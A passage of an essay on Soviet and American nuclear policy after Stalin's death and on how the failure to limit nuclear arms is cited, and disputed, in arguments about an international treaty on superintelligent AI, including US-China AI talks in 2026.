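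Khrushchev and Molotov sharply criticised Malenkov at a meeting of the party's Central Committee in April. He then took back the remark in public, predicting that the Soviet Union would crush any atomic attack and that capitalism would collapse as a result. The physicists' article never appeared. Smirnov and Zubok presume that Khrushchev, Molotov or both vetoed it, though the minutes of the April meeting were still closed when they wrote.

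The attack resumed on 31 January 1955, shortly before Malenkov's colleagues removed him as prime minister in February. Khrushchev called the remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and said it would be better to hand out coffins. Malenkov pleaded that he had overlooked the issue.

It is uncertain whether Khrushchev believed what he was saying. He may have used Malenkov's slip to get rid of him, since he took the same position himself a year later. But Craig and Radchenko found signs that he changed his mind more slowly than his story about the sleepless nights suggests. In May 1955 he was still saying that war had only been postponed. Before the Geneva summit that July, Soviet officials rejected a draft statement that a nuclear war would devastate the Soviet Union along with other countries. In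 December the leaders debated another document with a similar passage and left the passage in. By then they had read the report on their first two-stage bomb, whose designers had reduced its power to limit the damage. These papers are better evidence than the anecdote, and they suggest that in 1953 and 1954 Malenkov was more convinced of the danger than Khrushchev was.

### The bomb programme under the new leaders

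None of these men slowed the work. The Soviet Union had carried out three nuclear tests before Stalin died, and it carried out sixteen between August 1953 and the end of 1955, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. The army was also preparing to receive its first atomic weapons. In September 1954, six months after the physicists' warning, a bomber dropped an atomic bomb on a training ground in the southern Urals, and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle there.

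The struggle to succeed Stalin made the bomb more valuable to the contenders. Beria's colleagues arrested him on 26 June 1953. At a Central Committee meeting the following week, his former subordinates on the bomb project gave evidence against him, and Malenkov accused him of deciding to explode a hydrogen bomb without telling the government. Smirnov and Zubok call the charge absurd, because the test was still a month and a half away and his accusers gave the order for it themselves. They objected only that Beria had arranged it alone. One of the subordinates, Avraami Zavenyagin, told the meeting that the explosion would end a second American monopoly. On 8 August Malenkov boasted to the Soviet parliament that the Americans no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb.

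Beria's fall also showed Soviet leaders the danger of appearing too conciliatory, since his rivals accused him, among much else, of planning to give up socialism in East Germany. Nobody in Moscow could have felt safe offering the Americans a large concession that summer, and an American president who wanted a deal would have had trouble knowing whom to ask.

### Eisenhower's "Chance for Peace"

Eisenhower had similar fears. After reading a report on the Mike test, he said in his inaugural address that science seemed ready to give mankind "the power to erase human life from this planet". But he also wanted to be able to use nuclear weapons. According to Holloway, Eisenhower told the National Security Council on 31 March 1953 that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

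On 16 April 1953 Eisenhower responded to the changes in Moscow with a speech to American newspaper editors, known as "The Chance for Peace". He described what the arms race cost in schools, hospitals and houses, and asked the new leaders to prove their intentions. He wanted an armistice in Korea, a treaty for Austria, a free and united Germany, and independence for the countries of Eastern Europe. As trust grew, he said, the powers could limit their forces and put atomic energy under international control, with inspection by the United Nations. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, unusually printed the whole speech, along with a long reply that rejected the conditions but left room for talks.

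Eisenhower's speech was generous in tone, but its terms were demanding. Like Byrnes, he wanted to settle the peace in Europe before discussing the bomb, but he asked for more than Byrnes had, since no Soviet government was likely to give up Eastern Europe. Even so, according to White, who has studied Britain's part in easing the Cold War, he made the speech despite resistance from the State Department. Dulles regarded the Soviet gestures as a calculated attempt to weaken the West. Two days after the president spoke, Dulles told the same editors that Western firmness had changed Moscow's behaviour. If he was right, the sensible policy was to keep up the pressure.

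Dulles had some reason to be cautious. The British Foreign Office (1953) noted in a memorandum of 9 April that the eight leading members of Stalin's old Politburo had taken the main posts in the new government and kept roughly the same rank. All eight had carried out Stalin's policies for years. That record was a reason to doubt their promises, but Eisenhower could have met them without believing any.

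Churchill, prime minister again, wanted a summit. He had appealed for one without success in 1950 and 1951, and in May 1953 he told the House of Commons that the great powers should meet and seek an "easement of relations". Eisenhower and Dulles put him off, and in June he had a stroke. The leaders did not meet until July 1955, after Churchill and Malenkov had both left office. Stanke (2006), reviewing Klaus Larres's book on Churchill's diplomacy, says that Larres refuses to treat this search for an understanding as either "visionary brilliance or misguided foolishness".

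A summit in 1953 would have been an easy way to find out more about the new leaders, but Washington would probably have learned little from it about nuclear limits. Malenkov had not yet said that war would end civilisation, Beria was about to fall, and Churchill was thinking mainly about Germany and Europe. According to the dates in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), the United Nations bodies responsible for disarmament held no substantive sessions between the end of August 1952 and May 1954, so the first fourteen months after Stalin's death passed without any negotiation on nuclear weapons.

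### "Atoms for Peace"

Eisenhower's second speech did concern the bomb. In January 1953 Oppenheimer's panel, which had failed to stop the Mike test, had left the new administration a report urging the government to be more candid with the public about nuclear weapons. Officials spent much of the year drafting a frank speech about the danger but found the drafts too gloomy. Eisenhower also wanted to offer some hope, and on 8 December he presented his "Atoms for Peace" plan to the United Nations.

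Eisenhower proposed that the countries with nuclear programmes each give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency could start small and would not need worldwide inspections. He hoped the contributions would eventually reduce the stocks available for weapons.

The plan avoided the quarrel over inspection that had ruined the talks of 1946, but only because it set no limits. Each government could have kept making bomb material faster than it gave any away. Equal contributions would also have taken a larger share of the weaker side's stock. If the United States had ten tons of material and the Soviet Union one, 50 kilograms from each would have been 0.5 per cent of the American stock and 5 per cent of the Soviet one.

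The Soviet physicists found another flaw. In their article of March 1954, on its surface a reply to Eisenhower, they argued that spreading power reactors would spread the means of making bombs. They calculated that a 10,000-kilowatt plant would produce 130 to 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for dozens of bombs. This looks about ten times too high, but even a tenth of that would be enough for two or three. Lilienthal's consultants had reasoned the same way in 1946, when they refused to leave such plants in national hands. Molotov used the physicists' arguments in the formal rejection he gave Dulles that spring.

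Each government had made a proposal that the other could not accept. Soviet diplomats were still asking for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, as Gromyko had in 1946. Eisenhower's proposal eventually led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Moscow agreed in 1955 to help set up, but the proposal did not slow weapons production.

Eisenhower was also making the United States more dependent on those weapons. On 30 October 1953, less than six weeks before the speech, he had approved the "New Look" policy. He thought the rise in defence spending since 1950 was hurting the economy. The new policy would save money by relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation instead of large armies, and it treated nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". A limit on nuclear weapons would therefore have restricted the weapons he was counting on to replace those armies. He could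 have accepted one only if the Soviet Union had also reduced its army.

### The cost of waiting

The American stockpile grew almost fivefold in four years. The Defense Department released the yearly totals in 2010.

| Year | Events bearing on limits | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Stalin dies; Eisenhower makes his two speeches; the Soviet Union tests the layer cake | 1,169 |
| 1954 | Malenkov warns of the end of civilisation and retracts; Moscow agrees in September to discuss disarmament by stages | 1,703 |
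| 1955 | The Soviet proposals of May; the Geneva summit; the first Soviet two-stage test | 2,422 |
| 1956 | Khrushchev declares that war is no longer inevitable | 3,692 |
| 1957 | Five-power disarmament talks run from March to September and fail | 5,543 |

The Soviet stockpile was far smaller. Holloway gives about 3,300 Soviet weapons in 1962, when the United States had more than 27,000.

Delay also made some kinds of agreement harder to check. Suppose inspectors could account for 95 per cent of a country's weapons. The United States could then have hidden about 58 bombs in 1953 and 277 in 1957. A ban on all nuclear weapons became less credible every year as each side accumulated more material that the other could not trace. A freeze would have been easier to check because inspectors could have watched the factories, but the Soviets would have had to let them into their plants and accept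 the American lead.

### The proposals of May 1955 and the historians

The best evidence that Moscow was willing to bargain came on 10 May 1955, after Malenkov's fall. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the Soviet delegation accepted the Western ceilings of between 1 and 1.5 million men for the largest armies, and the Western timetable for giving up nuclear weapons. It admitted that a government could hide bombs from any inspectors. It also proposed a ban on nuclear tests, the first such proposal by a great power, and offered to let observers watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of a surprise attack. The French delegate said the offer looked "too good to be true". But Soviet diplomats argued that countries did not yet trust one another enough to open their factories, and they wanted all foreign military bases closed within about two years. In September Harold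 Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, put a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the July summit.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, makes the strongest case against Washington. Using declassified American documents, he argues that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms and that the United States did not want a treaty. He draws on two models from game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would prefer mutual limits to an arms race, but each fears that the other will cheat. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the race, so reassurance and inspection, which can help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, are useless. Evangelista thinks that 1955 was Deadlock and attributes this to American domestic politics.

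Other decisions that year fit his account. In June 1955 Eisenhower approved an official review's conclusion that a pause in hydrogen bomb tests would not be in the American interest unless it was part of a complete disarmament agreement with safeguards. At Geneva in July he proposed "Open Skies," under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military sites and photograph each other's territory from the air. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, uses the proposal as its example of failure. Open Skies would not have limited weapons, and the Soviet proposals for limits included too little inspection.

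If Evangelista is right, there was no missed opportunity by Larson's definition, because only one side wanted the agreement. But if the United States could have had a useful treaty and did not want one, critics can still blame it for that choice. Evangelista's case is weaker on the Soviet side. The two sides' agreement on the main terms did not settle who could enter which factories, the question that had wrecked every earlier plan. Because the Americans withdrew their positions, they never found out how far Moscow would have moved.

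Historians who study 1953 usually ask about more than weapons. *The Cold War after Stalin's Death*, a Journal of Cold War Studies essay collection that Larres and Kenneth Osgood edited, examines whether the two sides could have reached a settlement that would have made the Cold War much less intense. The book grew partly out of three 1999 articles in which Mark Kramer showed how quickly Soviet foreign policy had changed. In the title of their introduction, Larres and Osgood ask whether the period was a lost opportunity, a turning point or more of the same. The speed of the Soviet changes supports the claim that relations could have been less hostile, but it is weak evidence that arsenals could have been smaller, because the Soviet leaders were making concessions on almost everything except arms.

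Mastny thinks asking whether leaders missed their chances produces only inconclusive answers, and prefers to ask why they did not reach an understanding. His chapter *Soviet foreign policy, 1953–1962* (2010) nevertheless has a section called "A missed chance", where he concentrates on what Soviet leaders wanted and did. Blaming only Dulles overlooks the role of the Soviet leaders who silenced Malenkov.

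Smirnov and Zubok give the physicists, above all Kurchatov, much of the credit for teaching Soviet leaders what nuclear war would mean. But they conclude that this knowledge made the confrontation worse, because the fear of falling behind was stronger than common sense. In their view, only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 sobered the two governments. Smirnov was a weapons physicist himself and may give his colleagues too much credit, but he and Zubok do not claim that the physicists' warning nearly led to a treaty.

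### Why fear of war did not lead to limits

Khrushchev could sleep again once he decided that nobody could use nuclear weapons. A leader who believes this has less need of a treaty, because mutual fear already keeps the peace, but he still needs enough weapons to keep the other side afraid. In February 1956 Khrushchev told the party congress that war was no longer inevitable because the Soviet Union now had the means to prevent it. Kurchatov and his colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts and asked for a ban.

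Eisenhower's advisers reasoned much as Khrushchev did. The document that set out the New Look predicted a time when both countries would have so many nuclear weapons that neither would want to start a general war, and it recommended building more of them. At Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, by then the Soviet defence minister, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded within a month. Zhukov, who had supervised the exercise in the Urals, replied that he personally favoured getting rid of such weapons. Neither man then proposed doing so. Khrushchev went home encouraged, thinking that his enemies probably feared the Soviet Union as much as it feared them.

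By the mid-1950s each leader knew that nuclear war was unacceptable, knew that the others knew it, and knew that they knew he knew it. Holloway calls this "common knowledge". It made war less likely, but it also let leaders threaten one another with less worry about the consequences. In January 1956, weeks before he spoke of peaceful coexistence, Khrushchev asked a delegation of Iranian parliamentarians whether they would find it interesting to catch several hydrogen bombs.

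The balance of forces gave Moscow another reason to keep building. American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe, Asia and North Africa, while the Soviet Union had no bases near the United States. A leader who feared an American attack would not have felt safer with a limit that preserved this American advantage. Party politics also discouraged limits. Evangelista observes that Soviet supporters of arms control often had to claim that the country was strong enough to limit its arms safely, because arguing from weakness or fear would have exposed them to the kind of political attack that Malenkov suffered.

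Khrushchev became more interested in limits once he felt that the Soviet Union had caught up enough. On 31 March 1958 he announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. Smirnov and Zubok think the physicists may have influenced him, because Kurchatov had asked Sakharov to write about the harm done by fallout, and Khrushchev personally approved some of the resulting articles. Early in 1959 he said that the country had "more than enough" nuclear weapons, and that December he proposed to cut the armed forces by more than a million men. By then five years had passed since the physicists had asked for a ban, and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles were just entering service. Craig and Radchenko conclude that gaining a limited ability to strike the United States turned Khrushchev's attention to controlling nuclear weapons.

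## How the story is used to argue for AI treaties

Khrushchev became interested in limits only after he had the weapons. People who want a treaty on artificial intelligence hope governments will act before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Many of them cite the first years of the nuclear age, especially the plan Baruch presented in 1946. Others cite the same years to show how hard it is to reach agreement, or reply that AI is too unlike the bomb for the history to help.

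### Advocates of a new Baruch Plan

The activist Rufo Guerreschi convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. In a fundraising post written around the start of 2026, he says it has ten member organisations, more than 40 advisers and a campaign to win over about a dozen people who might sway President Trump. He wants Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to lead a treaty that prevents superintelligence. He writes that the original 1946 plan "failed, and humanity has lived with the consequences ever since", and says Trump can "finish what Truman started". He thinks the political conditions may never again be as good as in 2025 to 2027.

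This argument depends on the strongest claim about the past, that better negotiation could have stopped the race. Guerreschi promises "a more effective treaty-making model", which implies that the method was the problem, but Stalin had ordered his crash programme almost ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Guerreschi also says that Truman acted in "a very similar political context". But in June 1946 one government owned every atomic bomb and every factory that could make one, whereas private companies in both the United States and China now build advanced AI. Beijing might be more willing to accept a treaty between more equal rivals than Moscow was to accept Baruch's plan, but in that case the plan is a poor model for the treaty.

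Guerreschi lists well-known people who have spoken of the Baruch Plan as a model, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and makes clear that they do not belong to his coalition. Some make much weaker claims than he does. In July 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore", which doesn't require believing that it would have worked in 1946.

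The campaign group ControlAI published its version of the story, *Cold War to Code War*, on 15 August 2024. It lists three occasions when nuclear war came close, in 1962, 1983 and 1995, and comments, "There was an alternative to these close calls." The alternative was the Baruch Plan, which ControlAI describes as complete American disarmament and a ban on nuclear weapons for everyone. It does not mention that the United States would have given up its bombs last, and this omission makes the Soviet refusal look like simple stubbornness. ControlAI also calls the power that countries give up in arms control "largely symbolic", which is a poor description of what Baruch asked of Stalin.

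ControlAI's recommendations are more modest than its historical claims. It proposes starting with shared technical standards and outside audits of AI systems, and working towards an international organisation. Its model for the early steps is SALT, the Soviet–American talks that led to limits on long-range missiles in 1972, which each side checked mainly with its own satellites. SALT is a better precedent than the Baruch Plan because the two governments reached an agreement. But each already had thousands of warheads by then, so SALT is a precedent for restraining a race that has already begun.

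Neither Guerreschi nor ControlAI mentions Stimson's 1945 proposal or the proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests. If the lesson is that leaders should at least try, these are better examples than the Baruch Plan, because nobody put them to Stalin.

Some appeals do not rely on any claim about the 1940s. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and urged governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms races. They treated the nuclear race as one that leaders can still stop.

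### Zaidi and Dafoe's study

Several of the scholars who cite this history when writing about AI rely on a March 2021 study by the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The study covers 1944 to 1951, although most of its evidence comes from before 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe draw ten lessons and follow each with the episodes it is based on. They rely mainly on other historians' work, and recommend Herken's *The Winning Weapon* as the most detailed and reliable account.

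They also acknowledge the method's limits. The period is a single case, and one large shock could have changed its outcome, so they advise readers to learn more from how officials reasoned and reacted than from the fact that control failed. They concede that they know much less about the Soviet side. They note that AI differs from the bomb in that private companies lead its development, its dangers are harder to picture, and limits on it would be harder to verify.

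Zaidi and Dafoe draw the lesson that secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information. Groves could win an argument about how long the American monopoly would last by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find uranium fairly quickly, but the secrecy rules kept them from making their case. Secrecy also hampered military planners. One plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including a reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities, when by Zaidi and Dafoe's count the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. They allow that secrecy sometimes helps leaders to cooperate, as in President Nixon's approach to China, because a hostile public cannot punish a gesture it does not know about.

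Zaidi and Dafoe think technical experts can have great influence if they understand politics. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants of 1946 the physics and drafted most of their report. He also introduced one of its errors, the belief that an additive could make reactor fuel useless for bombs. But the scientists had no response ready when news of the Canadian spy ring broke, or when Truman gave Baruch control of the plan. They also spent much of 1946 lobbying over whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that experts on a dangerous technology may do more good by shaping the political debate than by doing slightly more research.

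Support for international control was wide but weak. Some officials backed it because the public liked it, or because they expected Moscow to take the blame when the talks failed. Byrnes wanted to keep atomic policy inside his own department. These officials dropped the idea as soon as it became politically difficult, and sincere supporters gave up as well. In 1947 Oppenheimer met Baruch's successor to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe advise reformers to look for officials who are about to leave office and have little to lose. Stimson's case shows a weakness in this advice, since he retired on the day the Cabinet discussed his proposal and could not defend it afterwards.

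Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of 1946 "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They say saving the plan might have taken Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, rough equality of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, or a successful American attack on the Soviet programme, and they do not think clearer policymaking would have done it. This counts heavily against Guerreschi's hope that better methods and better access to the president will be enough. Zaidi and Dafoe are encouraged that officials took such radical proposals seriously at all, which is true whether or not anyone could have stopped the race.

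The last lesson they draw is that the alarm that made people want international control also made some of them want war. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed that the United States give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear plants hit with atomic bombs.

### What scholars have added since

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their main subjects are the early years of the technology, international strategy, treaties and institutions, and safety rules within countries. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that would fail, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

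Her sample favours this conclusion because she left out works that discuss the analogy without closely studying a nuclear case or theory, or that make no recommendations about AI. As a result, most outright sceptics appear only in her introduction. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the history, but weaker evidence that using it helps.

The works on the early years that Hatz describes mostly stop short of claiming that the race was preventable. Several can be checked against the Soviet evidence:

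- A 2015 report by Katja Grace examined Szilard's attempt to persuade physicists to keep their fission research secret, and found limited success at best. The record is less kind still, since the journals' silence was what alerted Flerov.
- Toby Ord argued in 2022 that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because their ideas will leak as the Manhattan Project's did. The leaks were real. But the Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, so a rival who has the design may still be some way behind.
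- Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have locked in American dominance. This is about half of the explanation, since Stalin also wanted a bomb of his own.

Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and doubt that governments will agree on AI before they reach a similar understanding. This fits Khrushchev's behaviour and suggests that a preventive treaty would be hard to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues were more hopeful in 2024, when they revived the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal report and argued that new technologies may need solutions on that scale. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that rival states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the facilities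 it would need. Their proposal is closer to Eliot's ultimatum than to Bohr's openness, although sabotage is a much smaller threat than atomic bombing.

*Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 essay by Daley, draws a warning for AI agreements from a later negotiation, over a ban on all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the dispute between the Americans and the Soviets was over how many times a year inspectors could visit the other country to check suspicious tremors. The Soviets offered three visits and the Americans wanted seven. They could not agree, and that summer they settled for a treaty that did not ban underground testing. Daley's argument rests on what governments did, so it does not depend on guesses about Stalin.

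### Critics of the comparison

Sceptics usually say little about whether the nuclear race was avoidable, because they think the answer does not matter for AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of fission is in weapons. A few governments can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but they cannot withhold any ingredient of AI in the same way, because companies smuggle chips and improve their software. And the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. They would rather build on the bodies that set standards for aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

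The point about general usefulness is strong, but the other two have weaker historical support. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear technology as dependent on scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials. Groves assumed the same about uranium and was wrong, because the real obstacle was the factories. The first few bombs also did not change everything at once, as Byrnes discovered in London.

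Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear technology and AI both need physical inputs that few countries control, but think the differences matter more. They say, for example, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use and AI does not. But Lilienthal's consultants rejected a simple ban in 1946 because they saw no such line in nuclear technology. In this respect, controlling nuclear technology was more like controlling AI than Klyman and Piliero allow.

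They recommend rules about conduct, which can last even when nobody can contain the technology. Their examples include Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the American–Soviet agreement on how warships behave near one another. They suggest that governments could warn each other about dangerous AI incidents or large training runs, in which developers use huge amounts of computing power to create a new model.

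Other critics object to the way of thinking that the comparison encourages. In a May 2023 statement, hundreds of AI researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, a reply written within about a year from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warned that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind the worst moments of the arms race.

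People who want to win an AI race also use this history. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first, and that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". The original project is a poor precedent for racing, since its German rival was never close. Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful. The head of an AI company can release a dangerous model with little outside check, much as an American president can order a nuclear attack alone. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from AI, which is an argument for delay.

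LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast of October 2026, that governing AI at home is more urgent than international agreements. Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests the opposite order. They think the American quarrel over domestic atomic law hardened party divisions on international control and might have done less harm if it had come afterwards.

Several of these writers also make small mistakes about the period. Most do not affect the argument, but other authors may copy them.

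| Source | What it states | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreschi | Truman's plan went to the United Nations on the day of Trump's birth | The date, 14 June 1946, is right, but Baruch presented the plan, and it never became a treaty |
| Guerreschi | A working Baruch Plan in place of the Treaty of Versailles would have changed the century | The Treaty of Versailles dates from 1919, before anyone had discovered fission |
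| Zaidi and Dafoe | Truman briefly considered attacking the Soviet Union after its hydrogen bomb test of 1953 | Eisenhower had been president since January |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | The vote of December 1946 took place in the Security Council | It took place in the atomic energy commission |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Byrnes lost his position in December 1945 | He remained secretary of state until January 1947 |
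| Hatz | Bohr, like Baruch, proposed an international body to control raw materials | Bohr asked for openness and general supervision, and left the details open |
| Klyman and Piliero | The United States and the Soviet Union had an absolute monopoly on nuclear weapons | They were the only two nuclear powers for about three years, until Britain's test of October 1952 |

The mistake about Byrnes matters most, because Zaidi and Dafoe use him as their second example of an official with little to lose.

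### What governments are negotiating

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments were talking about AI, but neither had announced any negotiation to limit how powerful AI systems become. Trump and Xi had agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials argued that such talks would teach Washington about Chinese advances and weaknesses. Vannevar Bush had seen a similar use for scientific exchange in 1945.

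Few observers expected more. Before Xi visited Washington in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rule out a slowdown completely, and Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) judged narrower cooperation on the worst dangers more likely than a sweeping agreement. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials had held a first round of talks while Trump was publicly rejecting new safety rules.

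The September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes statements from both governments, which differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for all AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

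Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Herken thinks the United States missed its best years for bargaining after 1945 because it was similarly confident in its lead.

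The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced the closest thing to a preventive limit. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives Bessent's account, which mentions other safeguards but no way to verify compliance. In that respect the agreement resembles the pledge Gromyko offered in 1946. It restricts how armies use AI but not what companies build. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

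An incident channel and a promise about military decisions could make the rivalry less dangerous without slowing it. A less hostile race is the least ambitious of the four outcomes people have in mind when they say the nuclear race was preventable. Guerreschi had counted on four meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 to produce much more. Three have now taken place, and the fourth is due in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are among the issues still unresolved.

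## What the nuclear case is evidence for

Even if every supposed chance between 1944 and 1955 to prevent the arms race was hopeless, we might still not know what to think about AI. The early nuclear age deserves some weight because it is one of the few times when leaders seriously discussed giving up a revolutionary weapon, but a list of its failures makes it look like stronger evidence than it is.

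### Six episodes, one rivalry

The six main episodes are the proposals to tell Stalin about the bomb, Stimson's direct approach, the 1946 plan, the hydrogen bomb test ban, the attempt to postpone the Mike test, and the opening after Stalin's death. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union during the first five, and Truman was president for most of those. Because the episodes share so much, they are weaker evidence that preventive agreements almost never happen than six independent cases would be.

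Of the five episodes in Stalin's lifetime, only the Baruch Plan of 1946 reached him as an offer. The other four are weak evidence about what a rival would accept, but they suggest that American leaders are slow to propose limits while they are ahead.

Famous failures are also easier to recall than quiet successes. In *Asterisk* magazine, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, points out that President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, according to *Asterisk*. Kennedy was relying on a secret study that named eight likely newcomers. Four of them eventually built the bomb, and one, South Africa, later dismantled its six warheads. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco banned nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 33 countries in the region eventually signed it, and it was preventive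 in the strict sense because none of them had such weapons.

These successes are also limited evidence, because most of the countries that held back had decided the bomb was not worth acquiring, and many had a superpower's protection. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted them to hold back but did not do so themselves, and together still had 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. The record is better evidence that two great powers can stop others from acquiring a dangerous technology than that they can stop each other.

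### A worked example

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States and China could reach a preventive agreement on AI, and then learns that the nuclear attempts failed. The figures here are illustrative. If such agreements are unattainable, failure was certain. If they are attainable with luck and skill, an attempt in the 1940s might still have failed half the time. Failure is therefore twice as likely if agreements are unattainable as it is if they are attainable.

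A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The new evidence doubles the second number, so the odds become 1 to 8, which is one chance in nine, or about 11 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the nuclear case and the AI case work the same way. Suppose there is only an even chance that they do. If they don't, the nuclear attempts failed for reasons peculiar to the 1940s, and had a 75 per cent chance of failing whether or not an AI agreement is attainable. The overall probability of failure is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if AI agreements are unattainable, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 if they are attainable. The ratio between them drops from 2 to 1.4, and the person's estimate falls only to about 15 per cent.

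| How the person counts the evidence | Ratio against an agreement | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the nuclear case | 1 | 20% |
| One case, with an even chance that it is relevant | 1.4 | 15% |
| One fully relevant case | 2 | 11% |
| Six episodes, of which the last five mostly repeat the first (1.1 each) | 3.2 | 7% |
| Six independent episodes (2 each) | 64 | 0.4% |

The bottom row mistakenly counts one episode as six independent ones. That choice changes the answer far more than any plausible dispute over how alike AI and the bomb are. If the successes in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons are 1.5 times as likely in a world where preventive agreements are attainable as in one where they are not, they raise the estimate from 11 per cent to about 16.

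### What decided the nuclear outcome

How much to discount the nuclear case depends on why it turned out as it did, and the reasons differed for the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb.

| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1945–1946 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival already committed | Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima | Soviet theorists had a design but no order to build it |
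| A leader's monopoly | The United States alone had the bomb | Neither side had the weapon, though the Americans led in fission bombs |
| A test visible from abroad | Little help, since the plans covered mines and factories | American aircraft could detect a test, but the Soviet Union could not |
| A known military use | Hiroshima had shown it | Plain to everyone, although Oppenheimer's committee thought fission bombs sufficient |
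| Secrecy | Hid Soviet work, and hid the American stockpile from most officials | Kept nearly everyone who might have suggested a test ban out of the discussion |
| Domestic politics | Congress opposed sharing anything without inspection | Congress and the Joint Chiefs pressed Truman to go ahead |

In 1946 Stalin's commitment to building a bomb and the American monopoly were enough to defeat a permanent ban. In 1949 they were weaker obstacles, and the test ban failed because nobody in Washington proposed it to Truman. The lesson people draw for AI will therefore depend on whether they expect it to resemble 1946 or 1949.

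On commitment, AI is somewhere between the two. Both governments want better AI, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes China catching up while both countries voice concern about the dangers. But a preventive treaty would forbid superintelligence, which nobody has built, and it is hard to tell what the two leaders think of it. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Since Trump uses the term for all AI, they may not have been discussing what supporters of a treaty mean by it.

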